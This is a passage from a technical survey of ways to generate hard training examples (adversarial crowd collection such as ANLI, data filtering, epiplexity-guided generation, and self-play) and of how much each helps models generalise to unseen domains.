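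A direct test of foresight would be to save a language model's list of expected domains and compare it with the text that users later send. Xu and colleagues instead held out classes such as sports news and sadness, which GPT-3 could name from memory because they were familiar long before it existed. In the direct test, the model might well anticipate a new forum about an old hobby, but it would have little chance of writing realistic examples if the forum's users coined their own slang after the list was saved.

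## Text written to be hard for a model

One way to get hard examples is to have a person or a machine write text until the classifier fails. The classifier then trains on the failures. A list of genres, by contrast, gives a generator subjects to write about but doesn't show which texts the classifier will get wrong.

### Crowd workers against a classifier

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset by paying crowd workers to fool models at the MNLI task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a passage. Each round had four steps:

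1. A worker receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that deserves that label.
2. The model labels the hypothesis. If it chooses the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model chooses another label, two people check the worker's label, and a third decides if they disagree.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and start the next round.

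One passage from the second round explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" to contradict the passage, but the model answered that the sentence followed from it. Two of the three checkers agreed with the worker, and one chose "neither".

| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Model disagreed with the worker | Checkers confirmed the error |
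|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with round 2 data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, instructions | 17.5% | 8.6% |

The checkers did not confirm 38% of the model's apparent errors in the first round, or about half of them in the later rounds, against better models. Many of the unconfirmed hypotheses probably had a wrong label or were too unclear for people to agree on. The checks seem to have worked, because an expert who read 500 confirmed examples from each round found only 3–4% ambiguous or debatable. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later sorted all the development examples by the kind of inference they require.

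The test sets contain only confirmed model errors. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds and three older datasets, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds' test sets. Guessing would score 33%. A version given the hypothesis but not the passage scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so including the passage raised accuracy by less than three points on the last two rounds.

A brief search found no scores on these tests for the leading language models of 2026. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) still uses the third round to test prompts whose examples vary in length. A high score today might partly reflect contamination, because the dataset has been public since 2019.

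Nie and colleagues also replaced part of the ordinary training data with adversarial data, keeping the total the same. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on the first round's development examples and from 27.1% to 42.0% on the third round's. It barely changed on the older datasets (from 89.8% to 90.3% on MNLI, for example). Adding the adversarial data to all the other training data raised accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but on a test of negation only from 61.9% to 62.2%.

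There is less evidence of a benefit on new kinds of passage. BERT scored 28.8% on the third round after training on two older datasets. Adding the first two rounds to its training data raised the score to 33.4%, which is still no better than guessing. The third round had both new sources and a stronger model to fool, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the new sources.

Collecting examples over more rounds might help. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) runs many small rounds and compares workers who write with no model, against a fixed model, or against one that the researchers keep updating. But it tests the trained models on new hypotheses about the same passages, so it can't show whether the extra rounds prepare a model for another domain.

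### A randomised test on other domains

ANLI differs from older datasets in other ways besides its method of collection, such as its longer passages and the bonuses its workers earned. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the adversary by assigning workers to groups at random.

Workers wrote five questions about the opening of each Wikipedia article they were shown and marked the answers in the text, earning 75 cents per set of five. All the articles came from the same pool of 10,000. One group earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled BERT, another earned the same bonus for fooling a similar model, ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model involved. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more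 than 150,000 questions.

The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the passages on which someone had fooled BERT. The first set contained the questions that fooled BERT, the second a random selection of questions from the same group of workers, and the third questions from the group that worked without a model. Each passage supplied the same number of questions to each set.

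The researchers then fine-tuned several models on each set, repeating this ten times. They tested the models on three adversarial datasets from earlier work and on the twelve collections in MRQA, a benchmark with sources from news to biomedical research. The table shows averages of the published scores for RoBERTa, which measure how often its answer exactly matched the correct one.

| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve MRQA collections |
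|---|---|---|
| Original data (23,100 questions) | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Random questions from the same group | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Questions written with no model | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| Original data + questions that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Original data + random questions from the same group | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Original data + questions written with no model | 28.7% | 47.7% |

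Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on most other data. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the original data lowered RoBERTa's MRQA average by 4.4 points, whereas adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it by 1.1. BERT itself did significantly better on nine of the twelve collections when trained on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones. On the biomedical collection, BioASQ, BERT scored 35.1% with ordinary questions and 23.5% with those that had fooled it.

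The main exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 38.1% after training on random questions from the adversarial group and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. DROP's creators had accepted only questions that existing models got wrong, and many require arithmetic.

Workers who earned a bonus when the model made errors shifted their questions towards its weak points. Among the development questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. In samples of 100, 7 ordinary questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 11 that fooled BERT and 18 chosen at random from the adversarial group. This shift would help in a new domain that tests the same weak points, such as DROP, but for most of the MRQA datasets, the model apparently needed practice with more ordinary questions.

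The random adversarial questions also gave better results than the ones that had fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Another possible reason is that selecting questions the model got wrong also selects mislabelled ones, as in ANLI before the checks.

### New domains and altered examples

"Robustness" can mean accuracy on new domains or resistance to small, deliberate changes in familiar examples. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues measured both in *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022). They compared ordinary training on one dataset with four alternatives: training on extra datasets, augmenting the data, using methods to remove known biases, and filtering the data.

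The filter, AFLite, also aims for hard examples, but it selects them from existing data instead of writing new ones. It trains many simple classifiers and removes the examples that are easy for them, on the theory that these contain shortcuts. Gokhale and colleagues kept only the hardest 10%. In the table, "new" means average accuracy on other datasets, and "altered" means average accuracy after changes such as swapped letters or synonyms.

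| Training | Inference, new | Inference, altered | Questions, new | Questions, altered | Digits, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 61.7% | 79.7% | 32.9% | 59.5% | 46.0% |
| Extra datasets | 63.3% | 80.0% | 42.7% | 61.0% | 47.4% |
| Augmentation | 63.1% | 80.0% | 32.4% | 60.5% | 53.2% |
| Removal of biases | 63.4% | 80.1% | 34.3% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| Hardest 10% only | 65.8% | 64.3% | 21.4% | 47.4% | 33.7% |

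On new data, filtering gave the best accuracy for inference between sentences and the worst for the other two tasks. But almost 90% of the gain on inference came from two parts of HANS, a test of whether models rely on words the sentences share. Accuracy on the original inference dataset also fell from 89.6% to 62.6%.

Discarding so much data must cause some of the harm, but Gokhale and colleagues found that, on digits, random sets gave better accuracy on new domains than filtered sets of the same size. Filtering also lowered resistance to attack on all three tasks, including all ten kinds of attack on digits.

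A method can improve robustness to new data much more than robustness to attacks. For questions, extra datasets raised accuracy on new data by 9.8 points but accuracy on altered questions by only 1.4. Success against an attack is therefore weak evidence that a method prepares a model for an unseen domain.

M-ADA, the augmentation method for digits, searches for images with high loss. It gained 7.2 points on new digits, while the bias-removal method gained 22.7. The bias-removal method is also a kind of augmentation, since it passes each image through a random filter to vary its texture and colour. As in Cho and Chunara's comparison, random variety helped more on digits than searching for hard examples.

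### Why the highest loss favours bad examples

Human checkers can reject a bad example, but a generator that maximises the loss without them has no reason to avoid one. Suppose π gives the share of careful readers who would choose each label for a text, and p gives the classifier's probabilities. If the label comes from one of those readers at random, the average loss is

H(π) + KL(π‖p)

Training can remove the divergence KL(π‖p), but the entropy H(π), which measures the readers' disagreement, remains even for a perfect classifier. If half the readers call a review positive and half call it negative, the loss is at least 0.69. A clearly positive review has a loss of only 0.51 when the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being positive. A search for high loss would therefore select the ambiguous review, even if the classifier had nothing left to learn from it.

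When a generator supplies the label as well as the text, it can do worse. Suppose it offers a film-review classifier five reviews, all labelled positive:

| Review | Is "positive" correct? | Classifier's probability for "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a moving film" | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "it is certainly a film" | Unclear | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "I came to sneer and stayed to cheer" | Yes | 0.30 | 1.20 |
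| "film the of of plot seven" | Meaningless | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| "a boring film" | No | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The third review is the useful one because it is clear to a reader and the classifier gets it wrong. But the mislabelled review has more than three times its loss, and the string of nonsense also has a higher loss. A classifier's answers to nonsense are more or less arbitrary, so a search over enough random strings will find some with a high loss. A generator trained on these scores would learn to write simple negative reviews and label them positive.

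When a filter keeps the generated examples whose labels a classifier disagrees with, improving the classifier raises the share of kept examples that are mislabelled. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 reviews and gives 50 of them the wrong label. A classifier with 80% accuracy disagrees with 190 of the 950 correct labels and 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so 17% of the kept reviews are mislabelled. At 98% accuracy, it disagrees with 19 correct labels and 49 wrong ones, so 72% are mislabelled. Similarly, unconfirmed errors in ANLI became more common as the models improved, and P-DRO carries a similar risk because it weights examples by loss.

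### Paying the generator for what a learner gains

Another option is to reward a text for how much a classifier improves by training on it. A researcher could set aside some reviews with reliable labels, train a copy of the classifier on one generated example, and measure how much its loss on those reviews falls. Training on "a boring film" with a positive label would probably raise that loss, and training on nonsense would leave it about the same.

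But the reliable reviews have to come from a domain the researcher already has, so this reward favours text that helps in that domain. A useful contract might get no reward if all the reliable examples are film reviews.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply a reward of this kind to language models, which learn by predicting the next token and so need no labels. Epiplexity, a quantity that Finzi and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026, measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The definition looks for the program P that minimises

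|P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ]

among all programs that run within a computing budget T. Here |P| is the length of the program, and the other term is the length of the data X once the program has compressed it. The epiplexity is the length of the best program.

A million random digits contain almost no learnable structure, because a program that stored them would grow by as much as the data shrank. The letters "ab" repeated a million times also contain very little, because a tiny program predicts them perfectly. An encyclopedia contains a lot, because a long program that captures grammar and facts shortens the data by more than the program's own length.

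Nobody can search through all those programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run:

S ≈ Σᵢ [ log 1/Pᵢ(Xᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Xᵢ) ]

Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on token i, and P_M is the final model. The sum is the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. In a simplified example with five equal stretches of training:

| Data | Loss in each stretch | Area above the final loss |
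|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Random text | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Structured text | 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 7 |

Random text has the highest loss in every stretch but the lowest estimated epiplexity, so this measure avoids the attraction to noise.

The final model doesn't exist during training, so Su and colleagues replace its loss with the current loss and reward each step for how much it adds to the estimate. They have not shown that maximising this proxy also maximises the true quantity, and leave that proof to future work.

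Half of their paper uses the proxy to choose among existing domains. Their program predicts how the loss on each domain will fall as training adds tokens from the others, then samples more from the domains with the largest expected gain. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.3% on ten language tests, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% with no selection. With a smaller model, the lead over the earlier method was only 0.1 points. Because the method only reweights existing domains, it can't cover a domain with no data.

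### A generator that follows the falling loss

To write new text, Su and colleagues start with two copies of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. One becomes the generator and the other the learner. In each of 6,000 rounds, the generator writes 32 texts, the learner trains on them for ten steps, and the generator receives the reward

r = Σ over x in B of [ log 1/P_before(x) − log 1/P_after(x) ]

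P_before and P_after are the learner before and after those ten steps. The buffer B holds texts the generator has written so far, including the latest. To save time, the program measures the average loss on only the new batch and sixteen earlier batches drawn at random.

If that loss falls from 3.50 to 3.47, the reward is 0.03. The program compares this with a running average of past rewards, say 0.02. Because 0.03 is higher, the program makes all 32 texts more likely in future. A below-average reward would have made them less likely. A useless text in a good batch gets the same credit as the one that caused the gain.

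The buffer is meant to keep the generator from being rewarded for noise. A learner can memorise a random string, but doing so doesn't help it predict the earlier texts.

Su and colleagues compared this reward with three alternatives: a fixed generator, a reward for text that is easy to predict, and a reward based only on the current batch. The paper describes the last of these as a measure of learning in one place and as the learner's loss in another, so its exact meaning is unclear. Lower perplexity means better prediction. GLUE is a collection of language tests, and the researchers used seven of them.

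| Learner's extra training text | Learner's perplexity on OpenWebText | Learner's perplexity on FineWeb | Perplexity of the generated text | Repeated four-token sequences | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 35.1 | – | – | 73.9 |
| Unchanging generator | 26.6 | 37.7 | 63.1 | 1.6% | 76.0 |
| Epiplexity reward | 27.4 | 39.4 | 58.2 | 0.7% | 76.7 |
| Reward for predictable text | 32.9 | 48.9 | 5.8 | 46.8% | 75.9 |
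| Reward on current batch only | 29.0 | 41.8 | 169.7 | 0.2% | 76.3 |

Real web text has a perplexity of 25.4 by the same measure. The reward for predictable text led to repetition, and the reward on the current batch pushed the generated text towards noise. Only the epiplexity reward kept the text about as natural as GPT-2's ordinary output, which supports the idea behind the buffer.

The evidence for better transfer is weaker. The GLUE average rose by 2.8 points, but text from the unchanging generator also raised it by 2.1, so epiplexity accounts for 0.7 points of the gain. Results varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs. Su and colleagues call the GLUE results preliminary because the differences between the generators are small.

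Most of the total gain comes from one test, CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are acceptable English. The CoLA score rose from 26.1 to 41.5, but the starting score had a standard deviation of 9.5 over three runs. On MNLI and film reviews, accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less.

### New domains or general skill

Before each GLUE test, the researchers fine-tuned the learner on that task's own labelled training data, so the tests do not use unseen domains in the sense of domain generalisation. The results instead measure how good a starting point the learner is for further training.

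The perplexity scores are closer to a test on new text, and they worsened. The learner's perplexity on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages that GPT-2 had not trained on, rose from 35.1 to 39.4 after the learner trained on the epiplexity generator's texts. When Su and colleagues added real web text to the buffer, but not to the learner's training data, its perplexity on OpenWebText moved back towards its original level, and its average accuracy on ten other tests, without fine-tuning, rose above GPT-2's.

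The published samples, early and late, look like web text such as news reports, questions and answers, and blog posts. In one late sample, a British chancellor tells Parliament about Europe and Russia, and another is about whether to publish a 3D magazine. Su and colleagues treat this stability as a success because the generator did not collapse into noise or repetition. For preparing a model for an unseen domain, however, it is a drawback, because the generator kept producing the kind of text it started with.

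The reward does not encourage the generator to write new kinds of text. The buffer contains only the generator's own texts, so a batch gets a high reward if it helps the learner predict similar texts. A contract, for example, would get a reward only if training on it also lowered the learner's loss on news reports and blog posts. In the main experiment, the learner's loss on new batches fell steadily, which suggests that the generator was partly making its texts easier to predict.

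Another experiment suggests that the benefit depends on GPT-2's pretraining. When both models started from random parameters, epiplexity-guided training left the GLUE average essentially unchanged. The most plausible reading is therefore that training on its own sort of text made GPT-2 slightly easier to fine-tune.

Earlier work had synthesized data for out-of-distribution generalization, so Su and colleagues' claim that this is "entirely new" is too broad. In 2018, Volpi and colleagues perturbed images to help models generalize to unseen domains. In 2020, L2A-OT generated new image domains and SSMBA generated new text for the same purpose.

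Rewarding a generator for a learner's progress is older still. Su and colleagues trace it to research on artificial curiosity, citing a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their more specific claim to be the first to optimise epiplexity during training is more plausible.

### Problems with answers a program can check

A generator can avoid wrong labels if a program computes the answer. For example, one model could write a short program that doubles a number and adds three, and another model could predict the output when the number is 5. Running the program gives the correct label, 13, without relying on either model's answer.

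A simple reward for the first model could be 1 − s, where s is the share of the second model's attempts that succeed. For example, a problem that the second model solves in two of eight attempts would give a reward of 0.75. If no attempt succeeds, the reward would be 0 instead of 1, so that the first model isn't rewarded for writing impossible problems.

Su and colleagues discuss several such systems as forms of self-play, in which a model improves by playing or working against another model or a copy of itself. Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) relies on running code. In SPIRAL (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025), language models play zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The task gets harder as the opponent improves, and the game's rules determine the winner.

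| System | Source of difficulty | What settles the answer | Material it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Crowd workers | Other people | Any text that people can judge |
| Absolute Zero | A model that sets problems | Running code | Problems expressible as code |
| SPIRAL | An improving opponent | The rules of the game | Games with a clear winner |
| Epiplexity-guided generation | A generator rewarded for the learner's falling loss | Nothing | Text without labels |

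According to Su and colleagues, SPIRAL improved results on reasoning tests by 10% without human-curated training data. The tests were not games, so this is a form of transfer. But like the GLUE results, it concerns a skill that many tasks share, and a model can become better at reasoning without learning how users of a new forum express praise.

Checkable answers also don't guarantee that problems stay useful. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use epiplexity to diagnose self-play after the fact. They argue that models keep improving only if the system that generates their problems keeps raising the epiplexity of the data. Otherwise, two models could keep exchanging correct arithmetic problems without either learning anything.

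Running code cannot supply the correct answer for most of these text tasks, such as deciding whether "The steering is unpredictable" is praise or whether a comment on a new forum is toxic. A partial solution is to choose the answer before writing the text. A program could pick a notice period of 30 days, have a language model write a contract clause around it, and then test whether the classifier can identify the period. But if the language model writes "thirty working days" by mistake, the stored answer is wrong, and a reward for difficulty will favour that clause.
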